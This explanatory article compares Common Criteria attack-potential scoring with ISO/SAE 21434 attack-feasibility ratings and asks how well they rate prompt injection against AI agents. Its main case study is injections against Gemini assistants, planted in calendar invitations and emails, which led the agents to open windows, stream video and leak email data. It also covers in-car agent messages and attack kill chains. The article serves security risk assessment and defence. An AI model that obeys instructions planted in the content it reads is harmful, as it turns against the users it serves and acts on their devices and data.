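# Attack potential and attack feasibility ratings for prompt injection against AI agents

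## What attack potential, attack feasibility and prompt injection are

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack on a computer system requires. Evaluators use it under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. They base the score on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment the attack needs. Carmakers use the same five factors under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, to rate attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack.

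Prompt injection is a newer kind of attack that fits neither method well. The attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attack may be only a few sentences long. Once somebody publishes wording that works, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and software can generate more. Few authors have directly addressed whether the five factors still measure anything useful for such attacks, and the question remains open.

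### Why the standards rate effort

A safety engineer can often measure how likely a failure is, for example by testing how fast brake pads wear out in a laboratory. But attackers choose their targets and change their minds when the rewards change, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to what they will do next.

The attacker's motivation is of limited use as a substitute. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), the manual for Common Criteria evaluators, explains why. Motivation can indicate the likelihood of an attack, but it yields a probability only at the extremes, where an attack is either imminent or not expected at all. It can indicate the value of the asset, but that value is subjective and depends largely on what the owner thinks the asset is worth. It can also indicate the expertise and resources an attacker is willing to commit,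 but these are measures of effort.

Effort has the advantage that an evaluator can examine it by attempting the attack on the product and recording what it took. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a paper on drawing attack paths as graphs, points out that *probability* is a misleading name for the result, though some standards use it, because nobody can compute the result as a statistical probability. An easy attack may never happen because nobody cares to try it, and a government may carry out a very difficult one because it wants to badly enough.

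### The five factors and their points

The levels of each factor run from least to most demanding. In the Common Criteria manual they have these meanings:

- Elapsed time is the total that an attacker spends noticing a possible weakness, developing a method and mounting the attack. Evaluators estimate it for the worst case.
- Specialist expertise is general skill, as opposed to familiarity with the particular product. A layman has none. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies when separate steps need strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.
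- Knowledge of the target is public if an attacker can get it from, say, the internet, and restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams at the developer. Critical knowledge belongs to a few individuals.
- Window of opportunity covers access. It is unlimited when the attacker runs no risk of detection and can get as many samples of the product as the attack needs. Easy means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples; moderate means less than a month and fewer than a hundred; difficult means at least a month or at least a hundred. The level "none" is for attacks that cannot fit the window, for instance an attack that needs two weeks against a key that changes every week.
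- Equipment is standard if the attacker can readily obtain it, and this level includes internet downloads and simple attack scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire or build: power analysis tools, hundreds of linked PCs, more extensive attack programs. Bespoke equipment needs special production, has restricted distribution or costs a great deal.

The CEM assigns points to the levels as follows.

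| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| | Proficient | 3 |
| | Expert | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | 8 |
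| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 |
| | Restricted | 3 |
| | Sensitive | 7 |
| | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 |
| | Moderate | 4 |
| | Difficult | 10 |
| | None | No points: the attack path is not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| | Specialised | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 |

Under the CEM, several proficient people working together still count as proficient, and clearly different sets of specialised equipment for distinct steps count as bespoke. "None" means that other measures in the product's intended environment block the attack, so an evaluator should not read it as one step beyond "difficult". An evaluator can choose an intermediate value when a case falls near a boundary.

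She then adds up the points and looks up the total in the second table, which links each total to five grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A developer who applies for certification picks a grade, and the grade sets how strong an attacker the product has to withstand. At the two lowest grades, that is an attacker with Basic potential. AVA_VAN.3 raises the requirement to Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 raises it to Moderate, and AVA_VAN.5 raises it to High.

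| Total of a successful attack | Attack potential required | Grades the product still meets | Grades the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1, 2 | AVA_VAN.3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1, 2, 3 | AVA_VAN.4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1, 2, 3, 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |

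An invented but conventional example is an attack on the electronic controller of a door lock. An expert (6 points) needs a month (4), interface documents that the manufacturer shares only with its partners (3), physical access to the controller for a couple of weeks (4), and power analysis tools that she has to buy (4). The total is 21, which is High. The controller would fail an evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers of High potential, but it would still meet AVA_VAN.4.

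Now suppose somebody posts the interface documents online. The score for knowledge of the target drops from 3 points to 0, which lowers the total to 18 and the attack's rating to Moderate. The controller now also fails AVA_VAN.4, although its design hasn't changed.

### What the points are worth

Common Criteria states that these values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may have to adjust them to the type of technology and its surroundings, with guidance from the authority that oversees the evaluation. The smart-card industry also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it.

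The factors also overlap, because expertise, hardware or software can each replace time. In the CEM's points, an expert who needs a day scores 6 for expertise and time together, and a layman who needs two months scores 7, so two quite different attackers can get nearly the same sum. That is reasonable if the factors really trade off at those rates, but the rates are a convention.

According to the CEM, an attacker with little expertise normally cannot do much with sophisticated equipment, but this can change when other people create attack tools that take little expertise to use and distribute them freely, for example over the internet. This matters a good deal for attacks made of text. The CEM therefore recognizes that attack tools can be copied, but it treats this as an exception to a rule about expertise and equipment, and its table has no separate row for it.

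### From attack potential to attack feasibility

Common Criteria certification ends in a verdict on a product, whereas carmakers need a measure of risk to decide which of many possible attacks deserve attention. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines risk in terms of impact, meaning the size of the damage, and attack feasibility, meaning the "ease of successfully carrying out" the actions in an attack path.

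Threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, combines them. An analyst lists the assets in a vehicle system and the damage that could follow if someone compromised them, and rates the impact from negligible to severe. She then identifies the paths an attacker could take to cause that damage and rates the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the rating of the most feasible one. A matrix converts impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition for type approval, so the ratings affect what a manufacturer can sell.

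ISO/SAE 21434 does not fix how the analyst must arrive at the feasibility rating. An annex of guidance offers a method based on attack potential, derived from ISO/IEC 18045, which is the ISO edition of the CEM. It also offers two others, one that uses the exploitability metrics of CVSS (a common scheme for scoring software vulnerabilities) and one that looks only at the attack vector, that is, whether the attacker comes in over a network, from an adjacent one, locally or by physical access. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the annex's example values for the attack-potential method:

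| Factor | Levels and points in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; up to one week 1; up to one month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
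| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The car standard differs from the CEM only in the names of two knowledge levels, the missing level "none", and elapsed time, where it has fewer steps. The bands use the same cut-offs, which also appear in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, but the labels are in the opposite order because a higher attack potential means a lower attack feasibility.

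| Total | Attack potential (CEM) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

The door-lock attack, at 21 points, therefore has High attack potential and Low attack feasibility. The opposite directions are confusing, but each suits its purpose. A certificate describes how well a product resists attack, so a higher number should mean a tougher product. A risk assessment combines feasibility with impact, and a higher rating for either should raise the risk, so high feasibility has to mean an easy attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) rates an attack path's feasibility as high if it takes low effort and very low if it takes very high effort. In the standard's example matrix,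 an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 3 if its feasibility is low and 5 if it is high.

The coarser steps for elapsed time can change an attack's rating. If the door-lock attack takes two months instead of one, the time is worth 7 points in the CEM's table and the total becomes 24, which is still High. In the ISO/SAE table, the time is worth 17 points and the total becomes 34, so the feasibility falls from low to very low, nine points past the threshold. This comparison comes from reading the two tables together and appears in neither standard. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that EVITA, an earlier project on security for in-vehicle networks, assigns 10 points to anything between one month and six.

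Judgements about the attacker can change a rating just as much. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to make a chip skip a security check, and it received each of the four ratings under different assumptions about who the attackers are and what they already know. Access alone can account for 10 points, because a car's owner has unlimited time with it, while a stranger would have to remove a part and put it back unnoticed.

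*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simulated attack that feeds a car false readings of its position in the lane. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on confidential design data, but this one needed only recordings of normal traffic on the car's internal network. It pushed the simulated car 1.25 metres sideways, more than the 0.9 metres from the lane's centre to its edge. Because the attacker no longer needed inside knowledge, the attack potential score fell by 13 points and the feasibility rating rose from low to high, as it should when an attack takes less effort.

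In the same experiment, cruder attacks set off the car's intrusion detectors 66 to 100 per cent of the time, while the new attack never exceeded 2.4 per cent. The standard calculation gave the new attack and four of the cruder ones the same maximum risk value. It included effort and impact but left out the chance of detection.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the mechanism as a loop in which software sends text to the model, processes its output (which may name a tool to run and its inputs), and puts the result into the model's next input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its situation over many turns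 and pursues a plan, whereas a language model alone takes one input and returns one output.

Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The software fetches them and combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), her request and the text of the emails into a single input for the model. One email is about lunch on Thursday, and its sender has added a sentence below the signature asking AI assistants to end any summary with a remark about penguins.

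The model may leave the sentence out, or it may mention that the email contains an odd request. If the summary instead ends with a remark about penguins, the sender has carried out a prompt injection. The sender needed only an email address to do this, and never had access to the assistant or needed to know which company made it.

NIST explain that this works because a language model does not receive data and instructions in separate channels. The lunch email is data for the model to summarise, but it arrives as the same kind of text as the request to summarise it. NIST compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

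The penguin email is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from a third party through content the assistant read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The woman would be the attacker if, for example, the developer's standing instructions limited summaries to a hundred words and she typed a sentence designed to make the model disregard them. The difference affects how access is rated, since a direct attacker has to be able to query the system, while an indirect one has to control something the system will read. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who in this case only asked for help with her mail.

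The penguin example is harmless, but attackers can deliver harmful instructions the same way. NIST's examples include making an email assistant forward messages to an inbox the attacker controls, or send the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list. An agent's tools make these attacks serious because they turn the model's output into actions. In March 2025, NIST judged that the available defences did not offer full protection, and that designers might do better to assume that injections will get through and limit what the agent can then do.

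The attack text is the wording an attacker plants. Everyone who receives the lunch email has a complete copy of the attack text and can paste it into an email of their own to try it on a different assistant. With the door lock, a second attacker who had read the expert's notes would still have to buy the power analysis tools and get hold of a controller.

Researchers usually report how well an attack text works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If the lunch email goes to 200 people with the same assistant and 30 of their summaries mention penguins, the rate is 15 per cent. What the rate measures depends on what counts as an attempt. A paper may report the same percentage for one email sent 200 times, which tests how reliably that text works, as for 200 different emails sent once each, which tests how good the collection is.

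A success rate also does not measure effort. A rate of 15 per cent could come from a sentence that took a minute to write or from a month of automated search. The five factors do not account for an attack that works only some of the time. The basic model in Common Criteria leaves out reliance on "unlikely chance occurrences", though an evaluator can cite such reliance as a reason to depart from the points-based rating.

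## The view that the standard factors can be scored for prompt injection

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the TARA procedure of ISO/SAE 21434 to Google's deployed Gemini assistants. They scored 14 attack scenarios with the five standard factors plus a sixth of their own, then rescored them assuming Google had added defences.

The study grew out of a disagreement about how much effort attacks take. According to Nassi and colleagues, many people in industry thought attacks on deployed language models were impractical because they assumed an attacker would need training in adversarial machine learning, a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) and inside access to the model. These assumptions concern expertise, equipment and knowledge of the target, and a successful attack with a laptop and an email address refutes all three. The best reason to keep the factors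 for prompt injection is probably that people already argue about how practical the attacks are, and using the factors requires them to specify what kind of effort they mean and how much.

### The attacks on Gemini

The Gemini assistants ran on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They could read a user's email, calendar and files, and some versions could also control home appliances or open other apps. The attacker sent the victim an email or a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asked about the week's meetings or recent emails, Gemini fetched the title with the other results, and the instructions became part of the conversation. In several scenarios the harmful action came one turn later, after a routine reply from the victim.

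Gemini has a central model and several specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Only the central model can start an agent, a rule meant to contain such attacks. But the calendar agent passes its output to the central model, and that output included the planted text. Working only on their own accounts, the researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler, streamed video from a phone through Zoom, deleted a calendar event and sent the subject line of an email to an outside server.

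The 14 scenarios are not equally well supported. For disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, Nassi and colleagues relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They say attackers could build the worm, which would mail itself to the victim's contacts, from the email theft.

### How the scores work

Each factor gets 0 to 3 points, and more points mean an easier attack. The scale therefore runs in the same direction as attack feasibility and in the opposite direction to attack potential.

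| Factor | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or smartphone | GPU, server or software-defined radio | Cluster of GPUs | Tools that only threat actors own, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient: graduate-level computing skills | Expert: doctorate-level skills in AI | A group of experts |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often, such as certain hours of the day | About once a month | About once a year |
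| Knowledge | None, or public information | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant is implemented |
| Elapsed time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | A routine request, such as asking for recent emails | A less common request, such as asking for recent documents | Extensive, such as supplying information |

The analyst averages the six numbers and rates the attack very unlikely if the average is below 0.6, unlikely from 0.6, moderately likely from 1.2, likely from 1.8, and very likely from 2.4 up.

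The calendar invitation attack requires a laptop (3), graduate-level skills (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day (3) and a routine request from the victim (2), and it can be carried out at any time (3). The scores total 15 and average 2.5, which is rated "very likely". Thirteen of the 14 scenarios get this rating, and sceptics criticise the method for this uniformity. The exception is phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim also has to hand over personal details. Its total is 13 and its average 2.17, which is rated "likely".

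Nassi and colleagues describe the email address as restricted knowledge, which is worth 2 points, but their results table appears to list 3 for knowledge. With 3 points, the usual average would be 2.67 and the phishing average 2.33, so both would stay in the same band.

### From likelihood to risk

Nassi and colleagues rated impact on five levels, from negligible to critical, and used the highest rating among four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Switching on the boiler has moderate impact. Opening the windows is severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the residents. A matrix then combines impact with likelihood.

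They report that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list contains four critical, two very high and four high risks, which is ten of 14, or 71 per cent. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once for each of the two assistants it worked on, would give 11 of 15, or 73 per cent. The discussion gives disinformation a minor impact, which would make it a medium risk in the matrix, but the results list it as low.

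These slips matter less than how much the result depends on the individual scores. The attack's total of 15 is the lowest that counts as very likely, so losing a single point would change the label. Google Calendar users, for example, can choose to accept invitations only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people keep the default setting, and that a spouse, boss or colleague would be a known sender anyway. An analyst who was less convinced might give the window of opportunity 2 points, which would lower the rating to likely.

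The number of high risks, however, hardly changes. If an analyst took four points off every scenario, ten of the 14 would still rate high or above, because the matrix gives a high rating to any likely attack with at least moderate impact. So the conclusion that these attacks deserved urgent attention doesn't depend on any one disputed score.

### The scores with defences

The second round of scoring assumes a combination of five defences:

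- Context isolation keeps the material one agent has read from reaching the others.
- Chaining prevention limits how many agents or tools the assistant can start in one step without the user's confirmation.
- Input and output validation applies fixed rules to catch abnormal text, such as an attempt to call another agent.
- Control flow integrity stops the assistant from taking certain actions after it has read outside content, or makes it ask first.
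- A/B testing compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside content, and steps in if the two differ.

Nassi and colleagues reason that an attacker would need doctorate-level skills in AI to encode the instructions in a new way (1), a cluster of GPUs (1), details of how the defences work (0) and several months of preparation (0) to get past these defences. The attack could still happen at any time (3) and would need only a routine request (2). The total falls to 7 and the average to 1.17, which is just under the boundary of 1.2 and is rated unlikely.

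| Impact | Scenarios | Risk without defences | Risk with defences | Risk with defences if the score were 8 instead of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Video streaming, opening windows, email theft, worm | Critical | Medium | High |
| Critical | Phishing | Very high | Medium | High |
| Severe | Theft of meeting details | Very high | Medium | High |
| Moderate | Toxic content, boiler, lights, geolocation | High | Low | Medium |
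| Minor | Spam, deleted events, file download | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Negligible | Disinformation | Low | Very low | Very low |

The last column applies the study's matrix to a score that the study does not give but that its method can produce. An online calculator, *TARA Framework*, uses the same six factors and bands but has longer steps for elapsed time. It gives 1 point for one to six months and 0 only for a longer period. If "several months" means fewer than six, the defended attack scores 8 and becomes moderately likely, and six scenarios go back from medium to high risk.

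### Estimates and measurements

All these inputs are the researchers' estimates, but the evidence behind them differs between the two rounds. In the first round, the attacks had worked, so Nassi and colleagues knew that an ordinary computer and an email address were enough. They still relied on judgement for the expertise and time levels, and don't report timing anyone or asking computing graduates with no security background to attempt the attack.

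In the second round they had no defended system to attack, so the expert, the GPU cluster and the months of work are their estimates of what an attacker would need. Tests with automated attacks may show that the real requirements are much lower.

The estimate seems coarse. Nassi and colleagues sort the scenarios into five classes and list which defences apply to each, but they give every class the same six scores. They list only chaining prevention against the misuse of a single agent's tools, and all five defences against attacks that start other agents or apps. The identical scores imply that one confirmation rule is as hard to get around as the whole set. The score for user interaction also stays at 2, although several of the defences require the user to confirm an action. If the attacker needed the victim to press a button, 1 point would seem fairer, and the total would be 6.

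Carmakers are also tempted to credit a defence before anyone has tested it. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou propose giving a particular design no credit for resisting an attack step until the required evidence exists. Under that rule, the score for Gemini would stay at 15 until someone had built the defences and attacked them. That seems right for a system already in use. A rough forecast is still better than none for deciding which defences to build, as long as nobody later mistakes it for a test result.

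Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a reply published with the study, Google said it had introduced confirmation for sensitive actions, better detection of suspicious links, and classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. Google also said it had rerun the original prompts with many variations and found the defences robust.

The reply doesn't settle the second set of scores. Google's measures only partly match the five assumed defences, since Google lists confirmation but not context isolation or A/B testing. Google also gave no figures for how many variations it tried or how much effort went into them. Rerunning known prompts provides good evidence about those prompts and close variants, but weaker evidence about the resources a determined attacker would need to develop a new one.

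### The same attacks in Common Criteria points

Nassi and colleagues did not convert their scores into Common Evaluation Methodology points, but their descriptions are specific enough for a rough conversion.

| Factor | Without defences | CEM points | With defences | CEM points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day | 0 | Several months | 10–17 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Expert | 6 |
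| Knowledge of the target | Victim's email address | 0–3 | Details of the defences | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 0 | Any time | 0 |
| Equipment | Laptop | 0 | Cluster of GPUs | 4–7 |
| Total | | 3–6 | | 31–41 |
| Attack potential | | Basic | | Beyond High |
| Attack feasibility | | High | | Very low |

The ranges reflect choices the CEM leaves open. An email address reveals nothing about how Gemini works, so an evaluator could call the necessary knowledge public and give 0 points, or follow Nassi and colleagues in calling it restricted and give 3. "Several months" could mean three months (10 points) or six (17). The CEM lists hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, which suggests 4 points for a GPU cluster, but an unusually expensive cluster might count as bespoke and get 7.

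Neither result is close to a boundary. Elapsed time in the CEM includes finding the weakness, so "under a day" may be too low for the first attacker. But even a month of searching would add only 4 points, for a total of 7 to 10, and the feasibility would still be high. For comparison, ud din and Ahmed gave 8 points to their simulated attack on a car's lane position. A common scale lets readers compare an attack by calendar invitation with an attack on a steering system, which they couldn't do if prompt injection had its own scale.

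The defences change the attack's rating in the same direction under both methods, but by different amounts. They move it from the top band to the fourth of five on the scale that Nassi and colleagues use, and from the easiest category to the hardest in CEM points.

The results differ because Nassi and colleagues' method gives every factor the same weight. Going from a day to several months lowers an attack's total by 3 of a possible 18 points, while in the CEM it adds 10 to 17 points, which alone can lift a total across one or two boundaries. Suppose a proficient attacker needed seven months for an attack that otherwise resembled the calendar invitation. Nassi and colleagues' method would rate it as likely, with a total of 12 and an average of 2.0. The CEM would give it 22 to 25 points, which corresponds to a low or very low feasibility. Averaging doesn't cause the difference, because dividing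 every total by six leaves the attacks in the same order, and the bands could just as well apply to the totals.

Equal weights also let the easy parts of an attack offset the hard parts. With defences in place, 5 of the remaining 7 points come from the window of opportunity and user interaction, which the defences did not change. In the CEM an easy factor adds nothing to the total, so it can't offset a hard one.

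Nassi and colleagues redefine the levels for window of opportunity by how often the chance to attack arises, whereas the CEM bases them on access and the risk of detection. Both definitions give the easiest level to a single invitation that works at once. But if an attacker had to send two hundred conspicuous invitations before one worked, she would still get 3 points under the redefined levels because she could start at any time, while a CEM evaluator would have to consider whether anyone might notice. The redefined knowledge factor also mixes facts about the victim with facts about the product. A password, for example, is closer to a form of access than to knowledge of how Gemini works.

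The sixth factor, user interaction, has a precedent in the CVSS metrics. It makes little difference in this study. Without it, the usual average would be 2.6 before the defences and 1.0 after them, in the same bands as with it. Only phishing would be rated differently. It would become very likely, like everything else, and its risk would rise from very high to critical.

Breier and Hou explain that the automotive standard's attack-vector method rates every attack over a network as highly feasible. Its ratings therefore could not reflect the defences, and the calendar invitation would get the same rating whether the attacker needed an afternoon or a year.

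Converting the estimates for the defended system into CEM points magnifies any error in them. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment could get past the defences in three weeks, by trial and error and without inside information. The total would be 14 points (4 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment), and the feasibility would be medium instead of very low. If a proficient attacker with a laptop could do it in a week, the total would be 4 and the feasibility would be high, the same as without the defences.

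### Language models in vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434 was written for cars, and manufacturers now build language models into their voice assistants. But automotive researchers have mostly adopted the standard's structure and left out its feasibility ratings, so their work adds few scores of this kind.

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this view. The paper, by researchers from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, studies in-car assistants that exchange messages with outside agents, such as one that takes restaurant reservations. The protocol for these exchanges can confirm who sent a message but doesn't check its content, so a compromised outside agent can pass on planted instructions. One example is a false warning that the engine is about to fail, which could frighten or distract the driver.

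The software represents the system as a network of agents and data stores and searches it for the route from attacker to victim that takes the least effort. The effort for each step can include planting the text, opening a channel to the target if none exists, and getting the target to read the text. An attack that leaves an instruction in a message store takes little effort if the assistant checks the store automatically. If it doesn't, the attacker has to find a way to make the assistant check the store, which takes more effort.

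This captures part of what access and user interaction measure, but not how hard it is to get the model to follow injected instructions. Stappen and colleagues treat every connection as equally exploitable, though they acknowledge that the real difficulty varies with the target's safeguards. A short route through a well-defended assistant can therefore look easier than a longer one through an assistant with no defences. They suggest adding estimates of injection difficulty in future, which is roughly what the expertise, time and equipment factors would provide.

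Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, consider cars in which one agent interprets what the user wants and another proposes driving manoeuvres. They rate the severity of the threats and trace how a small distortion in one agent could spread to the other, but they don't score the attacker's effort. They object that existing automotive standards assume deterministic, predictable components, and Stappen and colleagues say much the same about TARA. The objection is fair, but an analyst can still use the five factors to assess what an attacker needs when the target behaves unpredictably. She also has to decide how often the attack must work.

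Research on other vehicle systems has also changed the factors, as Nassi and colleagues did. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on autonomous-vehicle cameras, uses the attack-potential method but drops elapsed time, on the grounds that most of the attacks exploit hardware features that distort what elapsed time means. It also replaces the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers tested each attack. Such changes can make sense for a particular technology, but they make totals harder to compare. Elapsed time can contribute up to 19 points, so leaving it out makes attacks look easier unless the rating bands change too.

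Breier and Hou also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models for automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. If so, an analyst might do better to report the separate levels than their sum. The Gemini scores support this to some extent, because a defender can see which assumptions to test from "expert, GPU cluster, inside knowledge, several months" but not from 1.17.

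### Other ways to rate attacks on agents

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study in healthcare, keeps only part of the method. It bases likelihood on two aspects of the attacker's capability, one of which is knowledge of business rules, such as how the system makes clinical decisions or hands tasks from one component to another. It rates an injection that directly changes a treatment suggestion as more likely than one that has to take over several stages, even if both enter at the same point. Nassi and colleagues, by contrast, give the same likelihood to spam and to an attack that moves from the calendar to control of a home's windows. The healthcare scheme at least shows that scores for prompt injection can differ when the analyst considers how much the attacker must understand about the task.

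*MATRA* (2026), which assesses an agent called OpenClaw, replaces the effort factors with qualitative judgements of likelihood, including how likely an attack is to succeed against the existing controls. It then combines attack routes in two steps. Suppose an attacker has to get text in front of the agent and also get data out. If the likelihood of getting text in is high by email and moderate by web page, the analyst uses the high rating, because an attacker would choose the easier route. If every way of getting data out has a low likelihood, the whole scenario is rated low, because both objectives have to succeed. The Gemini scoring has no such step and gives each scenario one set of numbers for the whole chain.

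*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as the first of seven stages. Later stages include gaining privileges, persisting in the system and spreading to new targets. An application that lets an attacker in but offers no way to persist, spread or do much damage poses less risk than one that allows all seven stages, so defenders have a reason to work on the later stages even if the first remains easy. However, the stages describe what an attacker could achieve and give little indication of the effort each would take.

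Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an approach that begins with attacks instead of estimates. Software applies three attack techniques to an agent that can send and retrieve email, and tries to make it reveal sensitive information. Tests like this could supply some of the evidence that the second round of Gemini scores lacks. An analyst would still have to work out how much expertise, time and equipment each technique requires before entering the results in a table of factors.

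## The view that the score is always the same and so tells little

Suppose someone finds a working attack text online, pastes it into an email and sends it to a stranger whose AI assistant reads the inbox. The attack needs a few minutes, no special skill, public knowledge, an email address and a laptop, so each of the five factors scores 0 and the attack feasibility rating is high. Every other published attack text that still works would get the same total. If most prompt injections are like this, the rating can't rank them or show that a defence has helped.

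No author seems to have published this argument about the five factors in full. Its support comes from the arithmetic of the standards and from studies of other scoring systems.

The width of the top feasibility band supports this view. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting point out in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that it is much wider than the bands below it. It has 14 possible totals, while medium has six and low has five. Suppose a new filter stops every published injection text, and an attacker must now be an expert (6 points) with specialised equipment (4) who works for up to a week (1). The total rises from 0 to 11, but feasibility is still rated high.

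A defence that adds months to the attacker's work should change the rating, but whether it does depends on which table the analyst uses. Röttgermann and colleagues list 4 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while Breier and Hou list 17. An attack that took an expert six months and scored 0 on everything else would total 10 in the first table (high feasibility) and 23 in the second (low). Some carmakers also use an older method, HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann and colleagues suggest setting the missing time score to half the sum of the other four factors. An attack that scores 0 on those four would then score 0 for time, however long it took.

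### Scores from other systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) comes closest to testing the argument. Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, with four systems: CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. OWASP Risk Rating, published by the non-profit software security group OWASP, multiplies likelihood by impact. SSVC is a decision tree that sorts flaws by how urgently they need fixing.

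Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every factor for every attack. The researchers checked the models' reasoning, averaged the ratings and measured how much each factor varied. Most factors varied little. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a published proof of concept. Typical skill levels were 6 or 7 out of ten for all seven attack types. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that such factors can't be used to tell the attacks apart.

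Their results for the eight prompt injections are more mixed than that conclusion suggests:

| System | Range of scores | Resulting categories |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 6.2–8.0 | 2 medium, 6 high |
| CVSS | 5.9–9.3 | 5 medium, 2 high, 1 critical |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 1.9–4.4 | 2 medium, 4 high, 2 critical |
| SSVC | No number | 7 immediate, 1 defer |

These overall scores combine effort with damage, so their spread doesn't refute the argument. The factors closest to those in Common Criteria are nearly constant. In the OWASP ratings, six of the eight prompt injections got 6 for skill level and six got 7 for opportunity. The main exceptions are the CVSS metrics for attack complexity, which was low for three attacks and high for five, and user interaction, which four of the eight attacks required.

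The study is weak evidence about attack potential, which was not one of the four systems. Averaging three models' ratings also pulls the scores towards the middle. GPT-4o at first gave two different attacks identical OWASP ratings. When the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three of the numbers by one point each, so some of the variation came from the request. As a check, the researchers had the models score nine known software flaws, and the CVSS results matched the official ones for seven. But those flaws were years old and their scores were public, so the models may have remembered the scores.

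Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no comparison group, such as 56 ordinary software flaws scored in the same way, so it's hard to know whether the scores for attacks on language models are unusually uniform. Flaws in web applications would presumably also be rated "network" nearly every time.

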